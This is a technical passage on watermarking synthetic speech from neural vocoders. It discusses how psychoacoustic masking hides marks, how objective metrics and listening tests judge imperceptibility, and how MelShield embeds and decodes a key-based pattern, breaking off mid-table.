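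Watermarks also show up in the mel-spectrogram. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* that earlier systems put the mark into "perceptible noise patterns in the mel-spectrogram", and illustrate this with speech marked by WavMark and by a second post-hoc method. *VoiceMark* (2025) likewise reports that other systems' marks leave visible traces in certain frequency bands, which an attacker could use to find or remove the marks.

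A visible pattern may still be inaudible. In Ji and colleagues' measurements, WavMark's mark was on average 38.6 dB weaker than the speech, and the other method's was 24.2 dB weaker. A strong vowel could hide the first easily and the second barely. Because the Mel-spectrogram is logarithmic, the same faint noise shows most clearly where the speech is quiet and does little to hide it. The marks in these pictures were also added to finished speech, so they are not evidence about vocoders.

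Masking leaves room for some changes to the Mel values. The Mel bands are narrower than the ear's filters, so an embedder can raise one band and lower its neighbour while the energy in the filter stays about the same. It can also put more of the mark where the speech is loud. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to set the strength of the mark separately for each Mel value, and their marked speech still scored well on PESQ. They note that working on the Mel-spectrogram doesn't guarantee good sound or a durable mark, and that the embedding has to adapt to the speech.

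### What training penalises

Liu and colleagues encountered the training penalty when they built VocBulwark. They argue that two of its losses, which compare the spectrograms of marked and original speech, would suppress the watermark if weighted heavily from the start. They therefore begin with low weights and raise them fivefold, in two steps, as the extractor learns to read the mark. The penalty made the mark harder to learn, but with all four vocoders tested, the finished systems still recovered about 99.9% or more of a 100-bit payload from watermarked speech that had not been altered afterward.

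One reason is that many waveforms match the same Mel-spectrogram, so a mark in the details it leaves open adds little to the Mel error. Another is that a small change to the Mel values also adds little when the vocoder already makes larger errors. Suppose HiFi-GAN's Mel errors, which average 0.22, follow a bell curve, and a watermark adds or subtracts 0.06 at random, about the half decibel estimated above for a vowel. The mark makes some errors larger and others smaller, so the average rises only to about 0.225.

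If the embedder changes the Mel-spectrogram before it reaches the vocoder, training even helps, because the vocoder has learned to reproduce its input.

### Audible or easily lost

Painter and Spanias report that audio compression can be inaudible at around 2 bits per sample, compared with 16 on a compact disc. Most of the detail in a recording therefore makes no difference to listeners. A watermark could be hidden in that detail, but compression is designed to discard it. A perfect codec would keep only what people can hear, so it would remove any inaudible watermark.

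Real codecs are less thorough. They round the components of the sound, which adds noise, and a faint mark can survive beneath this noise if the embedder repeats it often enough. Let each bit of the payload have an amplitude $a$ in $n$ places, and let the codec add independent noise of typical size $\sigma$ in each. If the noise follows a bell curve, an extractor that adds up all the places reads the bit correctly with probability

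$$P=\Phi\Big(\frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mark 10 dB weaker than the codec's noise, $a/\sigma$ is 0.32. One place gives the right bit 62% of the time, and 100 places give it 99.9% of the time.

The calculation fails if the codec sets faint components to zero, because nothing is left to add up. It also assumes that the mark and the speech stay aligned, but a vocoder or neural codec that rebuilds the waveform may not keep them aligned. The premise is reasonable as a caution about fragile details, but repeating an inaudible mark can make it much more durable than any single change.

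### Flaws that add up or provide cover

HiFi-GAN's average Mel error of 0.22 corresponds to 1.9 dB, close to several of the thresholds in the table. If the speech is already close to sounding wrong, adding a watermark might make it sound wrong.

But flaws in the vocoder's output can also hide a mark. Suppose a vocoder leaves some noise in a vowel, 15 dB weaker than the harmonics, and the watermark adds unrelated noise 25 dB weaker than the harmonics. The total noise rises by only 0.4 dB, which few listeners would notice. In a clean vowel, the same mark would be near the limit of what the harmonics can hide.

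A vocoder's flaws can hide a watermark only if they sound similar to it. A vowel whose upper harmonics are too weak, for example, sounds slightly dull and hides added noise less well than a correct one. Better vocoders also produce fewer flaws that could hide a watermark, so a mark that is inaudible in one vocoder's speech may need adjusting for its successor.

### A pause

In a pause, a watermark can hide only under the fading masking from the last word or below the threshold of hearing. Louder speech adds little cover. According to *Psychoacoustics*, raising the earlier sound by 10 dB may raise the threshold after it by only 3 dB. The 1 or 2 milliseconds before the next word cannot hide a mark either, because a mark in a 46-millisecond Mel frame would begin too early. Shortening the mark helps slightly because, in silence, the faintest audible level rises by about 3 dB each time a sound's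 duration is halved below 200 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond burst can therefore be about 6 dB stronger than a long one.

DiscreteWM, a system by Ji and colleagues, represents each short frame of speech by a numbered code from a fixed list, and stores a bit by choosing an even or an odd number. Replacing a code for silence with one for speech would add a lot of noise, so a second network picks the most plausible code that carries the right bit. When Ji and colleagues chose codes at random instead, PESQ fell from 4.45 to 3.96.

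Jin and colleagues avoid the problem in MelShield by weakening the mark in quiet frames. But a mark faint enough to go unheard in a pause is also easy to destroy. If the speech is at 60 dB and the pause at 20 dB, background noise 20 dB weaker than the speech is still 20 dB stronger than anything in the pause. Of the four sounds, the pause best fits the premise that free details are either audible or easily lost.

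### A sustained vowel

A sustained vowel is loud, but most of its energy is in steady harmonics, which hide noise poorly. Added noise is hardest to hear just above the frequency of a strong harmonic or formant, because masking weakens more slowly towards higher frequencies. Painter and Spanias describe a common model in which it weakens by about 10 dB per critical band (roughly one auditory filter) in that direction, but by 25 dB towards lower frequencies.

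Another option is to vary the level of a formant slowly. If each change lasts 200 milliseconds and stays within the 4 dB threshold, two formants can together carry about ten bits per second. Small timing shifts shared by neighbouring harmonics would add to this rate without changing the Mel values much.

### An "s"

An "s" is mostly noise, so it can hide a tone only a few decibels weaker. For noise hidden by other noise, Painter and Spanias cite a gap of nearly 26 dB, but they warn that this depends on the phase relation between the two. If the added noise is an exact copy in step with the original and 26 dB weaker, it raises the total level by 0.4 dB. Unrelated noise causes the same rise when it is only 10 dB weaker. The margin for a noise-like watermark may therefore be much wider than a 26 dB gap would allow, as long as the mark does not change the character of the sound.

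The phase of an "s" is also largely free, and the sound has no regular pulses that would help listeners notice a change. This makes it the best of the four sounds for hiding a mark. But much of its energy lies above 4,000 hertz, where a traditional telephone line or a low-pass filter removes it. MelShield leaves much of the room in an "s" unused because it uses only the middle Mel bands, roughly 800 to 4,000 hertz, which Jin and colleagues found gave a good balance between sound quality and durability.

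### A one-second clip

A one-second clip may contain a vowel, an "s" and a short pause, so the embedder can put more of the mark where the speech hides it best. But it has a limited number of places to repeat each bit. MelShield's middle region has 36 bands, or about 3,100 Mel values per second. With a 32-bit payload, each bit has the equivalent of 97 values. By the formula above, this is enough to read each bit with 99.9% accuracy when the mark is 10 dB weaker than the noise. The true accuracy would be lower, because neighbouring frames overlap and their errors are not independent.

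Ten seconds of speech would give the same accuracy with a mark another 10 dB weaker, so Jin and colleagues suggest longer audio as one way to reduce the mark's strength.

Ji and colleagues tested DiscreteWM on one-second clips. With 32 bits, PESQ, a computed quality score, was 4.45, and the extractor misread an average of 0.28% of the bits across clean speech and seven kinds of distortion. If the errors are independent, about 91% of clips would yield all 32 bits correctly. At 150 bits, PESQ fell to 3.92. The 32-bit result suggests that a second of speech has room for an account number, at least as measured by PESQ. But DiscreteWM marks finished speech and keeps its original phase, so a vocoder might not do as well.

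## How embedding quality is judged

Researchers usually compute a score to judge how much a watermark degrades speech, because listening tests take time and money. Most scores compare the marked speech with another version of the same speech, called the reference. For synthetic speech, the reference can be either the human recording that supplied the Mel-spectrogram or the unmarked synthesis, which the same vocoder makes from the same Mel-spectrogram.

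Evaluators can score watermarked speech against the original recording or against the same synthesis without the watermark. A claim that a watermark is imperceptible concerns only the difference the watermark makes, which the score against the unmarked synthesis isolates. A score against the recording also includes the vocoder's flaws, so it suits a customer who buys synthetic speech and cares about its overall quality. Speech generated from new text has no recording, so the unmarked synthesis is the only reference available.

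### PESQ with two references

Engineers designed PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) for telephone networks and speech codecs. The program brings the original and tested signals to the same level and aligns them in time. It then estimates how loud each frequency band would seem to a listener in each frame and adds up the differences, with extra weight for sound that only the tested signal contains. In the wideband version, identical signals score about 4.64. This version takes 16,000 samples per second, so it cannot measure anything above 8,000 hertz, where many vocoders still produce sound.

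Jin and colleagues computed PESQ against both references when they tested MelShield on LJSpeech clips. The table gives their results for several payloads.

| Vocoder and reference | No mark | 16 bits | 48 bits | 128 bits | 512 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN, against the recording | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 3.60 |
| HiFi-GAN, against the unmarked synthesis | – | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.93 | 3.54 |
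| DiffWave, against the recording | 3.70 | 3.68 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| DiffWave, against the unmarked synthesis | – | 3.61 | 3.56 | 3.50 | 3.09 |

Scoring watermarked speech against the original recording can understate how much the watermark changes the audio. With a 16-bit watermark on HiFi-GAN, this score falls only from 3.85 to 3.82. The score against the unmarked synthesis is 4.29. HiFi-GAN has no random input, so without a watermark the two outputs would be identical and score 4.64. The whole gap of 0.35 therefore comes from the watermark.

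A simple model explains why the recording hides so much of the mark's effect. Suppose the vocoder's error has size $V$, the mark has size $M$, and the two are unrelated. The marked speech then differs from the recording by

$$\sqrt{V^2+M^2}$$

and from the unmarked synthesis by $M$ alone. If $V$ is 10 and $M$ is 3, adding the mark raises the distance from the recording only from 10 to 10.4. The vocoder's larger error swamps the mark's. The same thing happens as the payload grows. Between 16 and 512 bits, the HiFi-GAN score loses 0.23 points against the recording but 0.75 against the unmarked synthesis.

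PESQ is not a true distance, and unrelated errors cannot explain every score. At 512 bits, HiFi-GAN's marked speech scores slightly higher against the recording than against the unmarked synthesis. The difference is only 0.06, and Jin and colleagues give no standard deviations, so it may mean little.

With DiffWave, the 16-bit mark scores lower against the unmarked synthesis (3.61) than against the recording (3.68). The likely reason is DiffWave's sampling freedom. If the marked and unmarked versions started from different noise, each had its own random error, and the distance between them was

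$$\sqrt{2V^2+M^2}$$

With the same sizes as before, that is 14.5, compared with 10.4 for the distance from the recording. The score of 3.61 would then mostly measure the difference between two runs of the vocoder.

Researchers can keep differences in starting noise from affecting the PESQ score by generating the marked and unmarked versions from the same noise. That is impossible when the noise itself carries the mark, as in Groot. Researchers then need a baseline, which is the PESQ score between two unmarked versions generated from different noise. If the marked version scores as well against the unmarked reference as a second unmarked version does, the mark has added nothing that PESQ can measure.

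### Post-hoc and in-generation methods in one table

The VocBulwark paper by Liu and colleagues lists post-hoc and in-generation methods together, with PESQ scores for one-second clips from LJSpeech. Five of the results are below, each with the score of its host signal before marking.

| Method | Payload per second | PESQ of the host signal | PESQ after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | about 4.64 | 4.39 |
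| WavMark | 32 bits | about 4.64 | 4.48 |
| VocBulwark on HiFi-GAN | 100 bits | 3.66 | 2.88 |
| VocBulwark on DiffWave | 100 bits | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| VocBulwark on BigVGAN | 100 bits | 3.34 | 3.49 |

AudioSeal marks a finished waveform and is scored against the unmarked original, so its 4.39 includes no vocoder loss. HiFi-GAN's unmarked speech scores 3.66. Even a mark that left HiFi-GAN's output unchanged would score 0.73 points below AudioSeal, so the table can't be used to judge whether post-hoc or in-generation marks are easier to hear.

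Comparing each marked vocoder with its unmarked version is fairer. On HiFi-GAN, VocBulwark lowers the score by 0.78 points, which is a cause for concern. MelShield's results show that such a drop can greatly understate the mark's own effect. The score can even rise, as it does with BigVGAN. Liu and colleagues trained their added module to keep the marked speech close to the original, so it may have corrected some of BigVGAN's errors while embedding the mark. A higher score against the recording is good for customers, but it does not show that the mark is inaudible.

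A fair comparison would add AudioSeal's mark to the output of HiFi-GAN and use the unmarked output as the reference for both methods. Jin and colleagues seem to have done this in their robustness tests, where every method carried 32 bits. After a change of volume, which has little effect on PESQ, AudioSeal scored 4.44 on HiFi-GAN's speech, WavMark and MelShield both scored 4.15, and a third post-hoc method, Timbre, scored 3.65. They don't name the reference, but it was almost certainly the unmarked synthesis, because HiFi-GAN's speech scores only 3.85 against the recordings. With this reference, an in-generation mark can match one post-hoc method and beat another, although AudioSeal still scores highest.

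A high quality score can also mean that the watermark is barely present in the audio. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, tested a version of their THRIVE system with half of its embedding method removed. It scored 4.64 on PESQ, but the extractor recovered only 48.9% of the bits, no better than guessing.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and ViSQOL

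The oldest measure treats the mark as noise and compares its energy with that of the host signal $x$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x_w-x\|^2}$$

Here $x_w$ is the marked speech. This signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does not account for masking, so it penalises a loud mark under a loud consonant more than a faint mark in a pause. In a comparison in *CochlearMark* (2026), WavMark had an SNR of 36.7 dB and a PESQ of 4.14. Patchwork, another watermarking method, had an SNR of only 24.6 dB, so its mark had about four times the amplitude, yet it had the best PESQ in the comparison, 4.52. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also warns that a high SNR need not mean good perceived quality. AudioSeal, which that work describes, is designed to hide as much energy as possible beneath the speech.

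SNR is even less suitable for vocoded speech because it depends on phase. In the phase experiment by Lee and colleagues, shifts of about 35 microseconds barely affected listeners' ratings. Shifts of that size reduce the SNR of a 1,000 hertz tone to 13 dB and that of a 4,000 hertz tone to 1.4 dB.

ViSQOL (Virtual Speech Quality Objective Listener) cuts the reference spectrogram into short patches, looks for the best match to each patch in the spectrogram of the tested speech, and converts the similarity into a score of up to 5. It therefore tolerates small delays, but it can miss changes that leave the spectrogram nearly intact. *A Phase Synthesizer for Decorrelation to Improve Acoustic Feedback Cancellation* (2025) tested phase changes meant to suppress acoustic feedback and found that ViSQOL scores changed little, while PESQ was more sensitive. A high ViSQOL score is therefore weak evidence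 that a watermark hidden in the phase is inaudible.

PESQ and ViSQOL can rank the same methods differently. Zhang and colleagues used both to compare marked speech from CosyVoice2 with the unmarked synthesis. SilentCipher, a post-hoc method, had the best PESQ score, 4.57, although its extractor recovered only 87% of the bits. GAMW came fourth of five on PESQ with 4.30, but first on ViSQOL with 4.97, followed by SilentCipher with 4.94. GAMW may do better on ViSQOL because Zhang and colleagues trained it to keep the Mel-spectrogram close to the original, and ViSQOL is based on spectrograms.

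### STOI, Mel-cepstral distance and SSIM

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how well people could understand the words. It splits the speech into $J$ frequency bands, each a third of an octave wide, and measures how closely the rise and fall of each band follows the reference:

$$\mathrm{STOI}=\frac{1}{JM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}d_j(m)$$

The term $d_j(m)$ is the correlation between the two loudness curves in band $j$ over a short stretch of speech ending at frame $m$, and $M$ is the number of frames. Because a constant change in volume doesn't affect a correlation, a mark that made one band twice as loud for a whole clip would leave STOI almost unchanged, although many listeners would notice a different tone. STOI also stays high when a flaw is obvious but the words remain clear. When Jin and colleagues added noise 10 dB weaker than the speech to AudioSeal's clips,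 PESQ fell to 1.08, but STOI was still 0.91. A high STOI score is therefore weak evidence that people can't hear a watermark.

Mel-cepstral distance (MCD) compares the broad shape of two spectra. It describes each one with a short list of coefficients, computed from the logarithms of the Mel values, and converts the distance between the lists into decibels:

$$\mathrm{MCD}=\frac{10\sqrt2}{\ln 10}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D}(c_{w,d}-c_{x,d})^2}$$

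The coefficients $c_{w,d}$ describe the marked speech and $c_{x,d}$ the reference. An MCD of zero means that the two descriptions match. Because the calculation starts from Mel values, it misses phase changes and most changes within a band. The result also depends on how many coefficients a program uses and how it scales, aligns and averages them. VocBulwark reports 6.28 for Groot, but THRIVE, by Liu and colleagues, reports 1.29 for the same method on the same dataset. AudioSeal's value is instead higher in THRIVE, at 0.82 compared with 0.009 in VocBulwark. Groot's PESQ barely differs between the two papers, at 3.39 and 3.34, so the marked speech was probably similar and the MCD calculation different. MCD values from different papers are therefore not reliably comparable.

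The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing, and researchers apply it to Mel-spectrograms as if they were pictures:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_w+C_1)(2\sigma_{xw}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_w^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2+C_2)}$$

In this formula, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_w$ are the means of the two spectrograms, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xw}$ is their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If a mark adds random variation with a standard deviation one tenth of the spectrogram's, SSIM is $2/(2+0.01)$, or about 0.995, ignoring the constants. The result is the same whether the variation falls in a loud "s", where it may be inaudible, or in a pause, where it may be obvious. Like MCD, SSIM also doesn't detect changes in phase.

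### Predictors that need no reference

DNSMOS, UTMOS and NISQA are neural networks that predict, from a single clip, the rating people would give it. Their developers trained them on different ratings. DNSMOS was trained on ratings of noise-suppression software, and it predicts separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. UTMOS was developed for a challenge to predict ratings of synthetic speech. NISQA was trained on crowdsourced ratings of several aspects of quality.

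Papers often label predicted quality scores "MOS", although no listeners rated the audio. In the MelShield paper, "MOS" means DNSMOS, and in the GAMW paper it means UTMOS.

The predictors have no reference, so they can only measure how good the marked speech sounds, not whether the mark changed it. A mark that makes a voice slightly deeper but keeps it natural should not lower their scores. On HiFi-GAN, VocBulwark's mark reduced PESQ from 3.66 to 2.88, but DNSMOS only from 3.35 to 3.33. These scores alone can't show whether PESQ penalized harmless differences or DNSMOS missed audible ones. DNSMOS also rated unmarked HiFi-GAN speech above AudioSeal's marked speech, which scored 3.20, again suggesting that DNSMOS is too coarse to isolate a faint mark.

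### How well the scores agree with listeners

Most research on this question concerns codecs that use neural networks to rebuild speech, much as a vocoder does. *Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (2020) found that PESQ scores followed listeners' ratings well for older coders, which describe speech with a few parameters, but poorly for coders that generate the waveform with a neural model. *NESC* (2022) attributes such mismatches to a bias in objective measures such as PESQ towards codecs that preserve the waveform. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) found that PESQ and ViSQOL systematically undervalued neural codecs compared with traditional ones.

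Lanzendörfer and Grötschla (2025) report a more favourable result in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs*. They tested four neural codecs and two vocoders that rebuild sound from a codec's internal values. Eleven listeners rated 11 clips of clean speech from each system. The correlation with their ratings (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.89 for both PESQ and STOI, 0.85 for ViSQOL, 0.68 for DNSMOS and 0.56 for NISQA. When the clips contained background sounds, the correlation fell to 0.19 for NISQA and −0.07 for DNSMOS.

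These findings are compatible. All six systems that Lanzendörfer and Grötschla tested rebuild the speech, so if this lowers all their PESQ scores by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same. The bias appears when a study compares systems that rebuild the waveform with systems that preserve it. VocBulwark's table does this, since its post-hoc methods keep nearly all of the original waveform while the vocoders make a new one. Part of HiFi-GAN's PESQ loss may therefore reflect differences that listeners would not mind.

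*Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 measures with listeners' ratings of 17 codec settings. UTMOS had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, and PESQ 0.73. But UTMOS and other predictors that don't use a reference recording gave nearly constant scores to the best codecs, even though listeners rated those codecs differently. Mack and colleagues suspect that the training data cause this, because listeners who rate clips from 1 to 5 may give every good clip a 5. PESQ distinguished the best codecs, but among poor and average ones it gave similar scores to systems that listeners rated up to 35 points apart on a 100-point scale.

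The reference-based version of SCOREQ, a newer neural measure, had the best agreement, at 0.87. SCOREQ also came first for clean speech in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, with 0.94. The MelShield, VocBulwark and GAMW papers do not report it.

Even a high correlation across codecs gives limited assurance about watermarks. Codecs range from poor to excellent, whereas watermarking methods compete within a narrow range near the top. Let $S$ be the spread of the true ratings and $e$ the typical error of the computed score. The correlation is then roughly

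$$r=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+e^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.89 implies an error about half as large as the spread. If the spread shrinks to a fifth of its size and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.36. PESQ can still identify a badly damaged clip, but a buyer can learn almost nothing from a difference of a few hundredths between two good methods.

No single PESQ score separates audible watermarks from inaudible ones. DAC, the best codec in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's test, scored 3.90, yet experienced listeners sometimes could not tell its output from the original. MelShield's watermark, which scored 4.29, may therefore be inaudible, but a watermark can sound different from a codec's errors, so only listeners can confirm it.

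### Ratings by listeners

In a standard MOS test, people rate how good the speech sounds, one clip at a time, so a listener who hears a faint hiss may still give the same rating. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, 200 of them determine the average only to within about 0.11 in either direction, so a mark that lowers the average by 0.05 would probably go unnoticed.

In *DualMark* (2025), sixteen listeners rated sounds from AudioLDM, a model that generates audio from text, on a scale from 1 to 100. Unmarked sounds averaged 62.2 and sounds with AudioSeal's mark averaged 63.9. With a larger AudioLDM model, the averages were 64.2 without the mark and 67.7 with it. There is no reason to think that AudioSeal improves sound, so these gaps probably come from chance, and a loss of the same size would be just as hard to interpret.

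MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor) makes comparison easier by letting listeners switch between a labelled reference and several other versions of the clip, which they rate from 0 to 100. One of these versions is a hidden copy of the reference, and at least one is an anchor, a deliberately degraded copy. The organisers can exclude people who rate the hidden reference poorly. According to *Scene-Aware Audio Rendering via Deep Acoustic Analysis* (2019), MUSHRA needs fewer participants than a MOS test for a statistically significant result.

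*XAttnMark* (2025) used MUSHRA to compare watermarks in eight five-second clips of speech and music. After screening, 12 listeners remained. The reference averaged about 95 and the anchor, which lacked everything above 3,500 hertz, about 25. AudiowMark, a post-hoc method, scored about 94, XAttnMark 91, WavMark 88 and Timbre 80. Timbre's mark was probably audible in some clips. The smaller gaps are less informative because the anchor sounds so bad that all good versions score near the top of the scale. MUSHRA's designers intended it for audio of intermediate quality, where everyone can hear the flaws and listeners judge how much they matter.

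### Testing whether people can hear the mark

In an ABX test, a listener hears two versions of a clip, A and B, one with the mark and one without. The listener then hears X, a copy of one of them chosen at random, and must say which it is. Someone who can't hear the mark has to guess and will be right half the time. Because this chance level is known, an ABX test directly measures whether the mark can be heard, unlike a rating test, which collects opinions about quality. Other discrimination tests, such as picking the odd one out of three clips, work on the same principle.

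If listeners hear the mark in a fraction $h$ of trials and guess in the rest, the expected share of right answers is

$$P=\frac{1+h}{2}$$

*Hide and Speak* (2019) applied an ABX test to a system that hides messages in speech. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave 20 answers for each of 50 clips, and 51.2% of the 1,000 answers were right. The paper concludes that the human ear cannot detect the changes, but the test rules out only obvious ones. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 54%. Assuming listeners guess when they hear no difference, they may have heard one in as many as 9% of trials. For clips from one of the two speech collections, 53.6% of the answers were right, which raises that upper limit to about 16%.

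To show that people hear a mark in fewer than 5% of trials, a test would need about 1,500 answers, with no more than half of them correct. Careless listeners and poor headphones also push the share of correct answers towards 50%, so a good test includes some clips with a plainly audible mark to check that participants can hear one.

A and B should be the marked and unmarked versions of the synthesised speech. If one of them is a human recording, listeners may recognise the vocoder's flaws in the other and choose correctly without hearing the mark. With a diffusion vocoder, both versions should start from the same noise where possible. If the mark is in the noise, a second group of trials can compare two unmarked clips to measure how often listeners hear the random variation alone.

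*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) used ABX tests to compare several watermarks added to existing speech. Its own method, WavMark and AudioSeal were about equally close to imperceptible, while listeners could more easily tell VoiceMark's output from the original. Few ABX results exist for marks made inside a vocoder. Jin and colleagues relied on computed scores, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAMW still needs listening tests, and Juvela and Wang asked listeners for ratings instead.

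ABX tests are stricter than everyday listening, so a mark that listeners detect in an ABX test may still go unnoticed in normal use. A claim of imperceptibility should still be judged by the stricter test. If the mark is audible, a rating test can then show whether it bothers listeners.

### What a fair test should report

A fair test should report scores against both references, with a measure of uncertainty for each average. In the THRIVE paper, Groot's PESQ scores have a standard deviation of 0.32 across clips. With two separate groups of 100 clips each, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their averages by about 0.045, which is more than the 0.03 drop in PESQ against the recording from MelShield's 16-bit mark. Using the same sentences for marked and unmarked speech removes much of this variation.

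Every score should appear with the payload per second and the clip length. VocBulwark embeds 100 bits in one second. LJSpeech clips average 6.6 seconds, so MelShield's 16 bits amount to only about 2.4 bits per second, and even its 512 bits to about 78. A table that lists only "16 bits" and "100 bits" doesn't show that the rates differ about fortyfold.

At least one listening test should compare the marked speech with the unmarked synthesis, preferably by ABX, and report the result with a confidence interval. Participants should hear speech marked with the same system version, payload and strength that researchers use to measure bit accuracy. Otherwise, researchers could show inaudibility with a weak mark and durability with a strong one.

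The last requirement is the false-alarm rate, the share of unmarked clips that the extractor wrongly accepts as marked. A quality score has little value without this rate, because a designer can make a mark fainter by accepting weaker evidence that it is present. Jin and colleagues accept a clip as marked when at least 61% of its bits match the expected message, and they report few false alarms at this threshold. However, the rate depends on the message length. If the extractor's output for unmarked speech is random, fewer than one in a million unmarked clips would pass with a 512-bit message, but about 11% would pass with a 32-bit message, where 20 matching bits are enough. Requiring 24 matching bits would reduce this to 0.35%.

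Bit accuracy alone can mislead. Liu and colleagues tested THRIVE and Timbre after HiFi-GAN had rebuilt the marked speech, and set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. One version of THRIVE recovered 86.0% of its 16 bits, but its detector found only 60.6% of the marked clips. Timbre recovered 81.6% of its 100 bits, and its detector found every marked clip. With 16 bits, random output matches 13 or more slightly over 1% of the time, so a clip needs at least 14 correct bits (87.5%) to count as marked. With 100 bits, it needs only 63.

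## Marking the Mel-spectrogram before the vocoder reads it

Two systems from 2026 edit the Mel-spectrogram and leave the vocoder unchanged. MelShield, published in May, adds a pattern computed from a secret key, and detecting it requires a stored copy of the unmarked Mel-spectrogram. GAMW, published in October, trains one neural network to design the pattern and another to detect it in the finished speech.

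### MelShield's pattern

Jin and colleagues scale the Mel values to lie between 0 and 1 and mark 36 of the 80 bands, numbers 20 to 55, in every frame. For each bit of the payload, a pseudorandom generator fills this whole region with the values +1 and −1. The secret key and an identifier for the clip determine the result, so anyone who has both can generate the same pattern later. The embedder adds the pattern if the bit is 1, subtracts it if the bit is 0, and combines the patterns for all the bits:

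$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} d_j\,S_j$$

Here $S_j$ is the pattern for bit $j$, $d_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, and $L$ is the payload length. All the bits share the same cells, where a cell is one band in one frame. Dividing by $\sqrt L$ keeps the typical size of $W$ at 1 however many bits it contains.

As an example with four cells and two bits, let the patterns be (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1), and let the message be 10. The embedder adds the first pattern and subtracts the second, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0) before scaling. To read the first bit, the extractor multiplies these numbers by the first pattern, cell by cell, and adds the products: 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. The total is positive, so the bit is 1. The second pattern gives −4, so the second bit is 0.

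The embedder adds the combined pattern to the clean Mel-spectrogram $X$:

$$X_w=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(X+\alpha\,(A\odot W)\big)$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the mark, $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and the clip function limits values to between 0 and 1. The mask $A$ has values between 0 and 1 that depend on the energy of each frame, so it weakens the mark in a pause. But it has the same value for every band in a frame, so within a vowel it can't make the mark stronger in the bands where the speech would hide it best.

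### Decoding with a stored reference

To check a suspicious clip, the owner computes its Mel-spectrogram, aligns it in time with the stored $X$ and subtracts $X$. The owner also subtracts the average of the difference. This cancels a change in volume, which adds the same amount to every logarithmic value. The remainder, $\Delta$, should contain the mark plus whatever errors the vocoder and later processing have caused. The extractor then computes a score for each bit:

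$$s_j=\sum_{c,t}\Delta(c,t)\,A(c,t)\,S_j(c,t)$$

A positive score means 1 and a negative score means 0. With the wrong key, the generated patterns are unrelated to the mark, so the scores scatter around zero and about half the bits are correct.

The stored reference lets the detector remove the speech from the calculation. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, also added a pattern of +1 and −1 values to magnitudes on a decibel scale, but their detector had only the marked music recording, so variations in the music acted as noise. They filtered out the broad shape of each spectrum, which typically cut the variance by a factor of almost four, so the detector needed only about a quarter as many values.

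Suppose the level in a cell of speech varies by 12 dB around its average, while the vocoder's error varies by 2.4 dB. The score's reliability grows with the square root of the number of cells, so an extractor without the reference would need $(12/2.4)^2=25$ times as many cells to reach the same reliability.

MelShield stores the unmarked Mel-spectrogram from before the vocoder, so the vocoder's own error stays in $\Delta$. With HiFi-GAN, an operator could do better by also generating the unmarked speech and storing its Mel-spectrogram instead. HiFi-GAN has no random input, so much of its error would be the same in both versions and would cancel. The operator would have to run the vocoder twice for every clip.

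Storing the Mel-spectrograms is affordable. At two bytes per value, a second of speech takes about 14 kilobytes, so a service that makes a million ten-second clips a day would add about 140 gigabytes daily. The larger difficulty is that an owner who has found the right record for a suspicious clip probably already knows which user ordered it, since the service could have stored the account number with the Mel-spectrogram. The mark is then useful mainly for confirming that the clip came from that synthesis and not from another user who entered the same text with the same voice.

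Alignment matters too, because MelShield's pattern changes completely from one frame to the next. Playing the clip 1% faster puts the pattern a whole frame out of place after 1.2 seconds. The owner can use the speech to keep the two spectrograms aligned, but Jin and colleagues did not test changes of speed or cuts. Kirovski and Malvar prepared for such changes by keeping each pattern value constant for at least 100 milliseconds and across neighbouring frequencies. Their detector tried 105 combinations of time and pitch scaling.

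### How many bits fit in a second

MelShield's 36 bands offer about 3,100 cells per second of speech. If we ignore the mask, the clipping and the vocoder's error, $\Delta$ is simply $\alpha W$, and the score for a bit has two parts. The bit's own pattern agrees with itself in all $N$ cells and contributes $\alpha N/\sqrt L$. Each of the other $L-1$ patterns agrees with it in about half the cells and disagrees in the rest, which leaves a random remainder of typical size $\alpha\sqrt{N}/\sqrt{L}$. Random remainders partly cancel, so together they reach only $\alpha\sqrt{N(L-1)}/\sqrt L$. The bit's signal therefore exceeds the interference from the other bits by

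$$R=\sqrt{\frac{N}{L-1}}$$

For 32 bits in one second, this ratio is 10. For 512 bits, it is about 2.5, and the extractor should get 99.3% of the bits right if the interference follows a normal distribution.

Jin and colleagues used LJSpeech clips of 1 to 10 seconds. The table compares the accuracy they measured on undistorted speech with the ratios calculated for one second and for a clip of average length.

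| Payload | Ratio $R$, 1 second | Ratio $R$, 6.6 seconds | Accuracy, HiFi-GAN | Accuracy, DiffWave |
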